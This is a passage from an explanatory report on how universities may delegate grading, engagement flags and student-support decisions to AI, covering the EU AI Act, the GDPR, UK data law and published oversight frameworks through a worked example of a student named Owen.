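In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), some students were happy to use an automatic grader for practice but wanted a human to verify grades that counted. They may have been thinking of an earlier exam system in the same course, where staff checked the marks. They gave accuracy as their reason, but on the evidence above, a human check may not make grades more accurate.

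An institution that wants marks to be accurate and also wants someone to be answerable for them has to arrange for both. A person can be answerable for a mark she didn't approve beforehand, as long as she can explain it to the student and change it. An anonymous second marker can raise accuracy without being answerable to anyone. The two aims can still affect each other, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that people's tendency to defer to automated systems seems to vary with accountability.

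Reviewing only the marks that students appeal can improve automated marking even when reviewing every mark would make it worse. Suppose software marks 1,000 quiz answers and gets 950 right, and a lecturer corrects 40% of the wrong marks she reviews but makes 8% of the correct ones wrong. If she reviews all 1,000, she fixes 20 errors and introduces 76. If she reviews only the 60 marks that students challenge, half of which are wrong, she fixes 12 errors and introduces two or three. Appeals work better here because students have already picked out the doubtful cases. Students may also bring information that the software lacked.

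Appeals don't catch marks that are too generous, and confident students are probably more likely to appeal than quiet ones, so the university would still need to sample unchallenged marks and compare groups of students. Students also need to know whether AI was used and how carefully a person checked its work. Jisc, the UK's technology body for colleges and universities, ran a marking pilot, and its report *Ethics, in Principle and Practice* includes one participant's suggestion of a traffic-light label. Green would mean that no AI was used, amber that an educator had reviewed and edited the feedback extensively, and red that a person had only looked it over quickly. With such a label, Owen could judge how much weight to give the words "checked by your tutor" and whether it was worth asking her to look again.

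## European law on emotion inference, risk scores and human oversight

In the European Union, the law limits some of a university's choices about what to delegate to AI, mainly through two acts. The AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses of AI and imposes duties, including human oversight, on uses it classes as high-risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers personal data of every kind and restricts decisions made by software alone.

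The AI Act divides responsibility between a system's provider, usually the company that developed it, and its deployer, the organisation that uses it. If Owen's university buys software that flags students at risk, the vendor is the provider and the university is the deployer. A university that builds its own software is both provider and deployer.

### A camera that reads boredom and software that reads clicks

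Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans selling, putting into service or using AI systems to "infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator. Two days later, the European Commission published guidelines for interpreting the ban, but courts don't have to follow them.

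The European Commission reads Article 5(1)(f) as applying only to emotion inference from biometric data, although the article doesn't mention biometric data. Elsewhere the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, and the Commission wants the two rules to have a similar scope. Biometric data here means data obtained by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face, a voice, a heartbeat or a typing rhythm.

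A webcam that labels Owen "bored" from his face during a lecture is therefore illegal, but software that labels him "bored" because he has stopped taking quizzes probably isn't, at least under this ban. A language model may also label the post "I can't see the point of this" as "frustrated", because the Commission says the ban doesn't cover emotions inferred from written text. But the ban does apply if the platform infers frustration from the rhythm of his typing.

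| What the software does | Does the ban cover it, on the Commission's reading? |
|---|---|
| Infers students' interest or attention with emotion recognition | Yes |
| Tracks where a student looks during an online exam, to catch the use of notes | No, because it infers no emotion |
| Uses the same eye tracking to detect anxiety | Yes |
| Infers emotion from the way someone types | Yes |
| Infers emotion from what someone writes | No |
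| Reads emotions in a language app that a learner uses outside any institution | No |
| Reads emotions in the same app when a university requires it | Yes |

The Commission gives no example about click logs. Counting logins doesn't measure anything about a student's body, so it should fall outside the ban on emotion inference. The status of mouse movements is less clear, because the Commission treats distinctive patterns of movement as behavioural biometrics. A vendor that adds "cursor hesitation" to its engagement score may bring a lawful product under the ban.

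The definition of biometric data is in dispute. Under the GDPR, data is biometric only if it allows or confirms the identification of a particular person, but the Commission doesn't apply that condition to the AI Act's ban on emotion inference. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* objects that recital 14 of the Act ties the term to the GDPR's definition. If a court agreed, a camera that estimates boredom but can't tell students apart might fall outside the ban.

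It is also uncertain whether the ban covers intentions. Suppose a system uses camera images of students' faces in a seminar room to predict who intends to drop out. Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, while the Act's definition of emotion recognition includes intentions. The European Commission and the Dutch data protection authority read the ban as covering both. The Future of Privacy Forum considers the point unsettled. A dropout prediction made from logins and marks doesn't raise this problem, since it uses no biometric data.

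The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The European Commission limits therapeutic uses to certified medical devices, and gives the example of helping students with autism. It rules out systems that detect depression or burnout in educational institutions, or that assess students' well-being, motivation or satisfaction with their learning. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't count. Even for a permitted purpose, an institution has to show that it needs the system and that nothing less intrusive would work. Owen's university therefore couldn't install cameras to look for students in low mood and justify them as a health measure, though it could still send him a message asking how he is.

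### Why faces are poor evidence of feelings

The ban rests partly on doubts about the science. Recital 44, in the Act's explanatory introduction, lists limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability among the shortcomings of systems that infer emotions.

Suppose 20 of 100 students in a lecture are bored. Twelve of them have a blank look and eight look attentive, so a blank look isn't a reliable sign of boredom. Of the 80 who aren't bored, 20 also have a blank look because they are tired, worried or concentrating, so it isn't specific to boredom either. A camera that detected every blank look would label 32 students bored and be wrong about 20 of them. The proportions might also differ in another country or another kind of class, which is the problem of generalisability.

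A better camera wouldn't correct those 20 labels, because the current one already records the faces accurately. The error comes from treating the expression as the feeling. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues raise objections of this kind in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a 2019 review that the Commission refers to.

Some critics worry that the ban will lose its justification if the technology improves. Kupiec, in *Teaching without emotions*, argues that it won't, because the main reason for the ban is institutions' power over students. A student who knows that the university is reading his face can't easily refuse or contest the reading, and a more accurate system would make the surveillance more effective. Recital 44 partly supports this view, since it mentions the imbalance of power as well as the weak science.

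But if power is the main reason, it is harder to defend a ban that leaves out text and clicks. Owen can't easily refuse to use his university's learning platform, and "he has lost motivation" is a claim about his inner state whether it comes from a webcam or a log. One difference is that he chose to write the forum post and chose its words, while he has much less control over his face. That is a good reason to exempt text but not clicks, because few students think of skipping a quiz as telling the university how they feel.

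A label that the ban doesn't cover must still comply with the GDPR, which requires personal data to be accurate enough for its purpose. Kupiec doubts that emotion recognition could meet this standard even under the medical and safety exceptions, because nobody can check an inferred feeling against a known answer. The same problem arises when a language model labels a post "frustrated". The university could more easily defend its record as accurate if it stored the post and noted that a model had suggested the label, instead of recording that Owen was frustrated.

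### Are most learning tools high-risk?

In *Fostering Human Agency in Age of AI*, Viberg and colleagues describe the AI Act as classifying most AI-mediated learning tools as high-risk. The Act's list is shorter than that suggests. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, in which point 3 of Annex III covers AI systems for four purposes in education:

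- deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including where the results "steer the learning process"
- assessing what level of education someone will receive or can have access to
- watching for and detecting forbidden behaviour during tests

The second purpose could apply widely. A maths program that works out what a pupil has learned and chooses the next unit seems to evaluate learning outcomes and use them to steer learning. If that is enough to qualify, many adaptive learning products are high-risk, and Viberg and colleagues are closer to the truth.

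The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the second purpose much more narrowly, covering only systems that contribute to summative evaluation, which counts towards a grade or qualification. Systems used only for formative evaluation, which helps students improve along the way, are not covered. The draft expressly excludes adaptive learning systems, intelligent tutors, and learning analytics platforms that track engagement and give teachers insights.

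On that reading, the claim that most learning tools are high-risk is wrong, though it was easier to make in 2025, before the Commission's draft guidelines appeared. The Commission gives recommending remedial modules as one possible use of an evaluation of learning outcomes, but leaves software that adjusts the difficulty of course material off the list of high-risk uses. A court could decide that this gives too little weight to the words about steering. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the draft isn't binding, and the Commission planned to adopt final guidelines by the end of 2026.

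The draft doesn't discuss dropout flags in education, so their status has to be inferred from the four purposes. A flag like Wisconsin's doesn't admit anyone, mark work or monitor a test. If a tutor uses it only to decide whom to contact, it resembles the engagement tracking that the Commission leaves off the list. An explanation of why Owen has stopped working, or a suggestion that his tutor offer him help, is probably off the list for the same reason. Any of these can still fall on the list if the university uses it for one of the four purposes.

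| Output about Owen | Use probably off the list | Use probably on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout flag | His tutor decides whether to contact him | The department decides whether he may enter the next year |
| Explanation of disengagement | His tutor reads it before writing to him | A lecturer takes it into account in his final grade |
| Support recommendation | "Offer him help with week five" | "Move him to the beginners' course" |

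The line between offering support and assessing someone's level isn't always this clear. In discussing the third purpose, the European Commission describes a system that recommends advanced calculus to one student and extra reading help to another with dyslexia. It also lists software that places pupils with special educational needs and recommends how much support they need. Yet it puts a learning companion that adapts material for dyslexic students outside the second purpose, because teachers don't use it for grading. A vendor whose product both adapts lessons and recommends a level of support would have to check each function.

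Whether a tool is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, even if a person makes the final decision. The Commission expects teachers to be able to override a tool that recommends a pupil's level, but still treats the tool as high-risk because a wrong recommendation could damage the pupil's education. A flag that isn't on the list of high-risk uses doesn't become high-risk just because nobody checks it.

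A deployer can change a system's purpose, as Racine's middle schools did with Wisconsin's dropout scores. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organisation that repurposes a system in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties. If Owen's university bought a system to flag students to tutors and then used it to decide who could continue, it couldn't avoid those duties just by citing the vendor's stated purpose.

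The list also doesn't rank tools by how much is at stake. If an EU country copied Nevada's funding formula, the score that directs nearly $200 million a year in Nevada would fit none of the four education purposes. Annex III separately covers public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for essential public assistance, but Nevada's money goes to schools, not to pupils. The score might therefore be subject to fewer duties than software that marks a final exam.

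### Exemptions for procedural and preparatory work

A system with a purpose on the list can still avoid high-risk status under Article 6(3) if it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider has to show that the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make.

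The exemption for procedural tasks covers work much like counting Owen's missed quizzes. The European Commission gives the example of software that calculates a weighted average of a student's grades, which a teacher then uses in the final evaluation. Sorting applications by the level of course applied for also qualifies, but ranking them or labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" does not, because the software then evaluates the material for the person who has to decide.

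Preparatory work has to come before the assessment and have very little influence on it. Translating an applicant's documents qualifies, and so does drafting questions that a teacher could ask to find out whether a student is ready for a course. A specific recommendation about that student doesn't, even if a teacher makes the final choice. The list of possible causes and questions for Owen's tutor would be borderline if the university used it to decide his level. The questions alone might count as preparation, but evidence for and against each cause is already an evaluation of him.

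The other two exemptions concern work a person has completed. An AI tool may point out ambiguous wording in a teacher's exam, but it can't replace the exam with a substantially different one. It may also compare a lecturer's marks with her earlier marks and point out an unusual pattern, provided someone properly reviews the discrepancy before changing any grade.

None of these exemptions applies to a system that profiles people. Under Article 6(3), a listed system that does so is always high-risk, however small its role appears. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR: automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance, interests, reliability or behaviour. A model that gives Owen a 62% chance of failing is therefore profiling him. The exemptions are for systems that leave the judgment to someone else, but a profile already contains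 a judgment about the person.

Profiling removes an exemption from high-risk status, but only systems whose purpose is on the high-risk list need that exemption. A dropout flag that helps tutors decide whom to call almost certainly profiles students, but profiling doesn't make it high-risk if its purpose isn't listed.

A provider also cannot avoid the rules by dividing a system into small parts. Suppose one module counts Owen's missed quizzes, another estimates his risk, and a language model turns the results into a recommendation on whether he should enter the next year. The counting module might qualify for an exemption on its own, but because its output feeds the recommendation, the European Commission would assess the whole chain as one high-risk system. The Commission applies the same principle to AI agents that work together.

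One of the draft's examples seems to conflict with these rules. An invigilator suspects a student of cheating, and an AI system analyses the student's typing and mouse movements and reports that they are consistent with cheating. The Commission exempts the system because it improves completed human work. But the system evaluates a person's behaviour from personal data, which looks like profiling, and the invigilator has only formed a suspicion. A university would be unwise to rely on this example before the final guidelines appear.

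Providers judge for themselves whether an exemption applies. Article 6(4) requires them to document their reasoning before they put the system on the market, to register the system, and to give the documentation to national authorities on request. A university buying a listed tool that the vendor calls exempt should ask to see the same documentation.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider has to supply the system in a form that enables the people in charge of oversight, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

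- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
- remain aware of the tendency towards overreliance, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

If a tool recommends whether Owen may enter the next year, letting his adviser reject the recommendation would meet only part of the human oversight requirement. The adviser would also need to know, for example, that the model's training data included no students who work nights.

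Article 26 adds duties for the deployer. The university must follow the provider's instructions and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell the provider and the authorities if it finds a serious risk. Where the university controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Students also have a right to know that the university is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

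These duties address some of the complaints about secrecy in Wisconsin. But a flag that helps counsellors decide whom to see would probably not be high-risk on the Commission's reading, so Articles 14 and 26 wouldn't apply to it. The GDPR would still require a school to tell pupils what it does with their data.

Even for high-risk systems, the Act is more specific about what overseers must be able to do than about whether they succeed. Article 14 calls for effective oversight, but neither it nor Article 26 sets a minimum time for each case or requires a university to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. Reviewers in experiments often accept wrong outputs, so knowing about automation bias may not prevent it. A university could more easily argue that an adviser with 18 seconds per case has the authority to override the system than that she has the "necessary support".

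Article 86 gives students a right to an explanation of some decisions that affect them. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a human makes the final decision. The decision must have a legal effect or affect the person to a similar degree, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

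Suppose Owen's department refuses to let him enter the next year, partly because of his score. Under Article 86, the department would have to explain what the score contributed and why it reached its conclusion. Telling him that an adviser had approved the decision wouldn't be enough. A chart of SHAP values might help explain the score's contribution, but it wouldn't cover the adviser's reasons or the rule the department applied.

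### What already applies and what waits until 2027

The duties for listed high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed them. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that the law postponed Article 6 until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including education, and until mid-2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, also gives the December 2027 date for Annex III uses.

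| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, on automated decisions | Since 25 May 2018 |
| Ban on inferring emotions in education | Since 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk classification, Article 14 oversight and Article 26 duties for listed education uses | From 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 right to an explanation | On paper since 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until December 2027 |

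Article 86 kept its original start date because it isn't in the chapter whose dates the Omnibus moved. But it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rule that makes an education system high-risk doesn't apply yet. A student who asked for an explanation today would therefore do better to rely on the GDPR.

The new duties may not apply to some systems until later. As passed in 2024, the Act exempted high-risk systems already on the market before the deadline unless their design later changed significantly, and gave those intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. A university choosing a system now can require the vendor, in the contract, to meet Article 14 from the start, whether or not the Act yet requires it.

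### When producing a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have a legal effect on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. An institution may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

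If the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A student who expresses their point of view can add information missing from the records, such as a father's illness.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice made it much harder for an institution to avoid Article 22 by having a person approve whatever the software produces. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and supplied these scores to banks. After a bank refused a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weights of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

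The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court of Justice was concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The applicant couldn't then use the rules on automated decisions to get an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank couldn't supply one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

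The AI Act's exemption for preparatory work depends mainly on what a provider intends a system to do. In the SCHUFA case, by contrast, the Court looked at how much influence the score had in practice. Describing a product as "decision support" may therefore give a vendor little protection under the GDPR.

### An adviser who always follows the flag

Suppose a vendor's software marks 100 students red, and an adviser at Owen's university takes the recommended step for all 100. Whether Article 22 applies depends on how she uses the flags and what the step is.

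If an adviser agrees with every flag the software raises, that suggests she isn't really reviewing them, but she may have read each file, spoken to the students and found that the flags were right. In guidelines issued in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. It should come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. An adviser who sees only a red label and presses "confirm" doesn't meet that standard, whatever her job title. Neither does an adviser who is able to override the flag but whose manager has told her not to.

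Whether Article 22 applies depends just as much on what the adviser does about the label. If she sends every student labelled red a friendly email, it almost certainly doesn't apply, because an invitation to talk has no legal or similarly significant effect. If she removes them from the course or cancels their funding, it probably does. The 2018 guidelines cite decisions about access to education, such as university admissions, as an example of decisions with a significant effect. Compulsory meetings and places on a tutoring programme fall in between. A student who misses out on scarce tutoring because he was labelled green might suffer more than one who receives an unwanted email, but he would have to show how much the missed help mattered.

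The SCHUFA ruling doesn't fully fit a university. SCHUFA was a separate business that calculated scores for its own purposes and sent them to banks. A vendor usually processes student data on the university's behalf, which leaves the university responsible under the GDPR for both the score and what follows from it. This leaves less of a gap in legal protection than the one the Court addressed. Owen could argue more simply that his adviser added nothing, so the university's own decision was solely automated. The ruling would matter more if an outside body scored students independently and several universities relied on its scores.

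The Court also did not define how strongly someone must draw on a score. An adviser who follows the flag in all of 100 cases without looking at anything else clearly draws strongly on it, but one who reads a few files and departs from the flag in five cases is harder to classify. To defend its process, a university needs to know what she looked at in the 95 cases where she followed the flag.

If Article 22 applies, the university needs one of the three permitted grounds. Consent is a weak ground because a student may not feel free to refuse. A contract is a valid ground only if the automated decision is necessary for it, which is hard to show if the university could reasonably use advisers instead. Schools have a further reason for caution because recital 71 of the GDPR advises against solely automated decisions of this kind about children.

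Students can also ask how such a decision was made. In February 2025, the EU Court ruled in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data. A complex formula isn't enough. An explanation to Owen would need to show which of his records the system used and how they affected the result, in terms he could use to challenge it.

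Many ordinary flags will fall outside both Article 22 and the AI Act's high-risk rules. If Owen's tutor reads his record, considers the flag and then writes to him, she has made the decision herself, and her decision has no significant legal effect. Owen can still ask for a copy of his score, have factual errors in the records corrected and, in many cases, object to the profiling. If the platform has lost one of his quiz results, these rights may help him more than a general promise of human oversight.

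Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewording it so that a contract could justify an automated decision even where a person could have made it. That would remove the main obstacle to a university relying on its contract with Owen. The proposal is in a separate bill on data rules, not in the AI Omnibus that became law in July 2026.

### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

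The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. Ministers can specify in regulations what counts as meaningful involvement.

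This puts into statute a test much like the one European data protection authorities had already set out in guidance. The adviser who confirms every red flag without looking further would probably fail it. UK courts don't have to follow the SCHUFA ruling, so they are less certain to treat producing the score as a decision in itself.

The EU and UK differ more when she fails the test. In the EU, the university would need one of the three permitted grounds, which are a law, a contract or explicit consent. In the UK, it could generally go ahead with a significant automated decision if it told Owen about it, let him make representations and contest it, and arranged for human intervention if he asked. Stricter limits apply if the decision relies on sensitive data, such as information about his health. So a UK university could often let software make the first decision and involve a person only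 when a student objects.

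## Four frameworks for deciding what to delegate

The law probably leaves universities free to use flags, labels and messages in ordinary student support, so they have to settle most questions about these outputs themselves. Four published frameworks could help. Two are a code of practice for UK colleges and universities and a matrix that matches human oversight to risk. Education researchers proposed the other two, a set of questions about who decides and an approach called stewardship.

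Suppose Owen's platform does four things. It labels him "disengaged" because his logins have fallen and he has missed two quizzes. It attributes his disengagement to lost motivation, citing his forum post, "I can't see the point of this." It messages his tutor, recommending a conversation with him about why the course matters. It cuts his weekly exercises from ten to six without asking anyone.

The cut could help if he has started working nights. But if he got lost in week five, he may lose the practice he most needs and might not find out until the exam.

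### Jisc's code of practice

Jisc's *Code of practice for learning analytics* first appeared in 2015, before language models could write explanations of a student's record, and has since been updated. Its duties fall on the institution, which has to decide who is responsible for learning analytics overall, for collecting, anonymising and analysing the data, for intervening, and for looking after the data it keeps. The institution should consult staff and student representatives about the design and monitoring of learning analytics. It must explain to staff and students which metrics it uses, how to interpret them and what it won't use them for.

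Jisc tells universities to recognise that analytics can never give a complete picture of someone's learning and may ignore personal circumstances. It says staff should therefore combine the results with other information, and universities should take steps to stop labels from biasing how people treat students. Students should normally be able to see the metrics and labels attached to them. A university with a clear policy on withholding analytics may do so when it thinks they would harm a student's progress or wellbeing, but it must show students the data about them if they ask.

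The rules on intervention are more demanding. The university should specify in advance when it will step in, what it will do and who will do it. It should normally ask for the student's consent to each intervention it proposes. It can make exceptions, for instance for safeguarding, but it has to state and justify them. It should also keep an auditable record of predictions and interventions, and review whether the interventions worked.

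Under these rules, the platform may label Owen "disengaged" if qualified staff have checked the metric and he can see the label, which gives him a chance to explain that he studies from downloaded notes. The message is acceptable if the university has made his tutor responsible for following up such cases. The automatic cut breaks the rule on consent, unless the university has an exception that covers it. If the exercises count towards his grade, the cut also changes his assessment, and Jisc says universities should use learning analytics for formative purposes only.

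The platform could ask Owen whether he would like fewer exercises. Jisc says that some interventions may need to come from a person rather than software, but doesn't say which, so a university could argue that a click on "yes" was enough. However, consent options must explain the expected consequences, so the platform would have to tell Owen when it asks that the four exercises cover material in the exam. He may not realise this when he is tired and is offered less work.

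### What Jisc's 2026 guidance adds

In October 2026, Jisc added guidance on using AI to monitor engagement and identify students who may need support. *The ethical application of AI in learning analytics* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the guidance, quotes two of its main points. The first is that organisations remain responsible for how student data is used even when a third party provides the AI tool. The second is that understanding a model means "being confident in its behaviour through validation and monitoring", which doesn't necessarily require reading its internal workings.

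Under the code, qualified staff should understand, validate and review every algorithm they use for predictions or interventions. University staff can't realistically trace how a large language model arrived at a sentence about Owen, so a strict reading of "understand" would rule out using one. Jisc's definition lets them rely instead on evidence of how the model behaves.

That works well for a prediction that Owen will fail. The university can compare the prediction with his eventual result, do the same for other students, and repeat the check every year. It works badly for the explanation that he has "lost motivation", because the university has no set of known reasons to check it against. By Jisc's definition, nobody at the university understands the part of the system that produces these explanations.

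Monitoring also finds only the problems that someone looks for. Wisconsin's dropout scores ranked pupils fairly well overall but differed by race among pupils who were equally likely to graduate. A university that checked only overall accuracy could miss a similar problem.

If Owen asks why the platform labelled him, a good validation result won't explain that either. It may show that the label is right for 85% of students, but he wants to know about his own case. The code separately requires universities to describe the processes behind their analytics clearly or make the algorithms transparent. That is easy with a fixed rule for "disengaged", such as fewer than two logins and two missed quizzes, but much harder with a language model that weighs the whole record.

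Downes thinks the guidance uses "ethical" in a legal rather than a moral sense, though he also finds common-sense advice in it. The distinction matters in Owen's case because staff can validate a model without deciding whether the university ought to keep contacting an adult who has chosen to do the minimum.

### From the code to a university's own rules

The University of Northampton illustrates how much a university has to decide for itself. Jisc (2026) announced in August that Northampton had chosen Jisc's platform and would extend access to all students from September. The platform combines attendance monitoring, engagement dashboards, case management and a student app. Jisc promotes it as a way to identify earlier which students need support and to strengthen attendance and compliance monitoring.

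Those two purposes need different rules. A student who has missed classes may welcome a call from a tutor but object if the same record goes to staff who check compliance. Under the code, Northampton should explain to students who can see the record and for what purpose. It also needs to decide how large a drop in engagement leads to a call, who makes the call, and what the student can refuse, because buying the platform doesn't settle these questions.

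Jisc both supplies the software and writes the code of practice. Its service page, *Learning analytics*, offers customers help with the ethical and legal groundwork and refers them to the code. This makes customers more likely to read it, but Jisc has an interest in universities adopting learning analytics, so its advice isn't independent evidence that they should.

### Matching oversight to risk

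Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose a method for any sector, including banking, education and healthcare. It starts with two ratings, influence and consequence. Influence is how much weight the AI's output carries compared with other evidence. Consequence is how much a wrong decision would matter, given how severe and how likely the harm is and whether someone would detect the error before it did damage.

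The two ratings together give a risk level:

| | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High influence | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Medium influence | Low-medium | Medium | Medium-high |
| Low influence | Low | Low-medium | Medium |

The risk level then determines the type of oversight:

- Human-in-command is for the highest risks. A person has primary authority over the decision, and the AI only supports it. That person can also decide when to use the system and pause it if it turns out to be biased.
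- Human-in-the-loop is for medium to medium-high risks. A person approves the output before anyone acts on it.
- Human-on-the-loop is for low to medium risks. The system works by itself while a person monitors it and steps in when something looks wrong.

One of Kandikatla and Radeljić's worked examples is software that predicts which students will drop out or underperform and recommends study or career options. They rate its influence as high because the predictions are central to decisions about tutoring and counselling. They rate the consequence as medium because a wrong prediction could discourage or stigmatise students, treat them unfairly, or damage the institution's reputation. Together these ratings give medium-high risk, so a counsellor or teacher has to review the output before acting. The reviewer should also talk to the student and look for recent personal problems that the model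 may have missed.

If Owen's tutor followed the example, she would ask him about his work and health before accepting the label "lost motivation". Asking him is more useful than approving the label on a screen.

The matrix becomes less clear when a university applies it to each of the four outputs. The "disengaged" label might have medium influence and low consequence if it only prompts the tutor to look at Owen's record. That is low-medium risk, so monitoring would be enough. The supposed cause has a higher consequence because it could lead the tutor to offer the wrong help. With medium influence, that makes it medium risk, which Kandikatla and Radeljić place under both approval and monitoring. A university could therefore cite the paper to justify either requiring a tutor to check every explanation or letting them all through.

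The message to the tutor has high influence if she usually follows such recommendations. Combined with medium consequence, that makes it medium-high risk, so she should review the advice before acting on it. The cut in workload also has high influence, because no other evidence or person plays a part in the decision. One lecturer might rate its consequence as medium because the platform can restore the exercises, while another might rate it as high because nobody will notice the gap in Owen's knowledge until the exam. A person must approve the cut if the consequence is medium, and must have primary authority over the decision if it is high.

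Kandikatla and Radeljić don't give a rule for combining severity, probability and detectability into "medium" or "high", so users have to make much of the judgment before they consult the matrix. The paper's examples don't always match either. It says credit approval decisions typically need human-in-the-loop review, but its detailed bank loan example comes out as high risk and requires human-in-command.

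The ratings are also circular. If the tutor starts checking every message against what she knows about the student, her own evidence carries more weight, so the AI's influence falls from high to medium and the risk falls from medium-high to medium. Monitoring may be enough for medium risk, so the university could use her checks as a reason to end them. The university can avoid this by rating the influence the AI would have without her review.

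Another limit is that counsellors review only what the system proposes. If one of Owen's classmates logs in every day but no longer understands the material, the platform may not recommend anything for her, and then no counsellor would review her case. In Wisconsin, more than a third of the pupils who didn't graduate on time had a green label. To find students like these, a university would have to check some of the students the system doesn't flag.

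### Asking who decides

Borchers and colleagues propose the Agency Allocation Framework, which has five steps for determining who has authority over a decision that affects a learner, rather than rating risk. They want researchers to write down the answers before collecting or analysing data, or before auditing an existing system, so that others can examine the assumptions. The order of the steps can vary, and people designing a system with students may need to go back and forth between the first two.

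The process begins by asking who makes a specific decision, such as whether Owen gets ten exercises or six next week. Whether the platform supports his agency is too vague a question to answer. Asking about a specific decision also makes it easier to notice what the platform has left out. Owen might prefer a later deadline to fewer exercises, but he can't choose one if the platform doesn't offer it.

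The next step is to identify who can initiate, veto or override the decision. Here the platform initiates the cut, and neither Owen nor his tutor can veto it beforehand. The tutor may be able to restore the exercises later, if she notices. The university and the vendor also share in the decision because they chose the rule that triggers the cut. Listing everyone involved matters because other people may still have most of the control even if the student can change his settings.

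Borchers and colleagues then ask how the system presents the choices. Suppose the platform posts a notice that Owen's workload will fall unless he objects within three days. He logs in once a week, so he has less than an even chance of seeing the notice in time. If the platform instead offered him the lower workload and waited for him to accept, he would still have a choice, and his workload wouldn't change just because he was away.

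The fourth step covers evidence and accountability. The platform has Owen's clicks, quiz record and forum post, but no data on whether he is working nights or wants fewer exercises. Borchers and colleagues ask researchers to state which interpretations are plausible, how to test each one, and who would be responsible under each, without requiring everyone to agree on one. For Owen, that means writing down that he might be short of time, stuck or ill before treating "lost motivation" as the reason for the cut.

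The last step is to choose when to judge the results. If Owen still completes four exercises a week after the cut, his completion rate rises from 40% to 67%, so after one week the cut looks like a success. By the exam, it may be clear that he has missed a topic, and by the following year that he isn't prepared for the next course. The university should also consider whether he can still reverse the decision at each point.

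The framework describes how people and software share authority, and Borchers and colleagues say they aren't advocating more or less automation. It therefore doesn't forbid the automatic cut. A university could complete all five steps, record that nobody had a veto, and go ahead.

Borchers and colleagues aren't entirely neutral, though. They recommend studying what they call bounded agency, in which a system gives learners a few choices that matter, explains the trade-offs and makes decisions reversible where possible. They also warn that systems designed to maximise predicted success may steer some students away from challenging material. On those grounds, an offer to Owen with a clear explanation would be better than an automatic cut.

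But giving Owen more choices won't necessarily help him learn. Borchers and colleagues describe an experiment in which Xie and colleagues varied how much choice Python learners had and whether they got extra information. More choice and information went with higher engagement and motivation but didn't improve learning. Xie and colleagues thought the effort of making decisions might explain this. If Owen is already exhausted from night shifts, asking him to plan the rest of the course alone could make things worse.

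### Stewardship

*From Prediction to Stewardship* uses "stewardship" to mean governing which AI outputs people may treat as knowledge about a learner and which may lead to action. It sets out five commitments.

The first framework is epistemic discipline, which means keeping claims within the evidence. If the record shows that Owen's logins fell from five a week to one, "Owen has lost motivation" is a guess about why. Stating that guess confidently doesn't make it a finding, and a study showing that tutors like such confident statements doesn't show that students learn more.

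Provenance and traceability mean keeping a record of the data, prompt, model and steps that produced an output. If the tutor wants to know where "lost motivation" came from, the university should be able to show her that the model relied on one forum post. This is consistent with Jisc's view that people needn't read a model's internal workings. Staff can record what went into the model without knowing exactly how it weighed each word. However, that record won't prove that the explanation is faithful.

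Accountable human oversight requires the university to specify what a person must interpret and question, and which decisions someone can review or contest. If the tutor is expected to question the cause of Owen's absence, she needs to see the evidence and the uncertainty as well as the recommendation.

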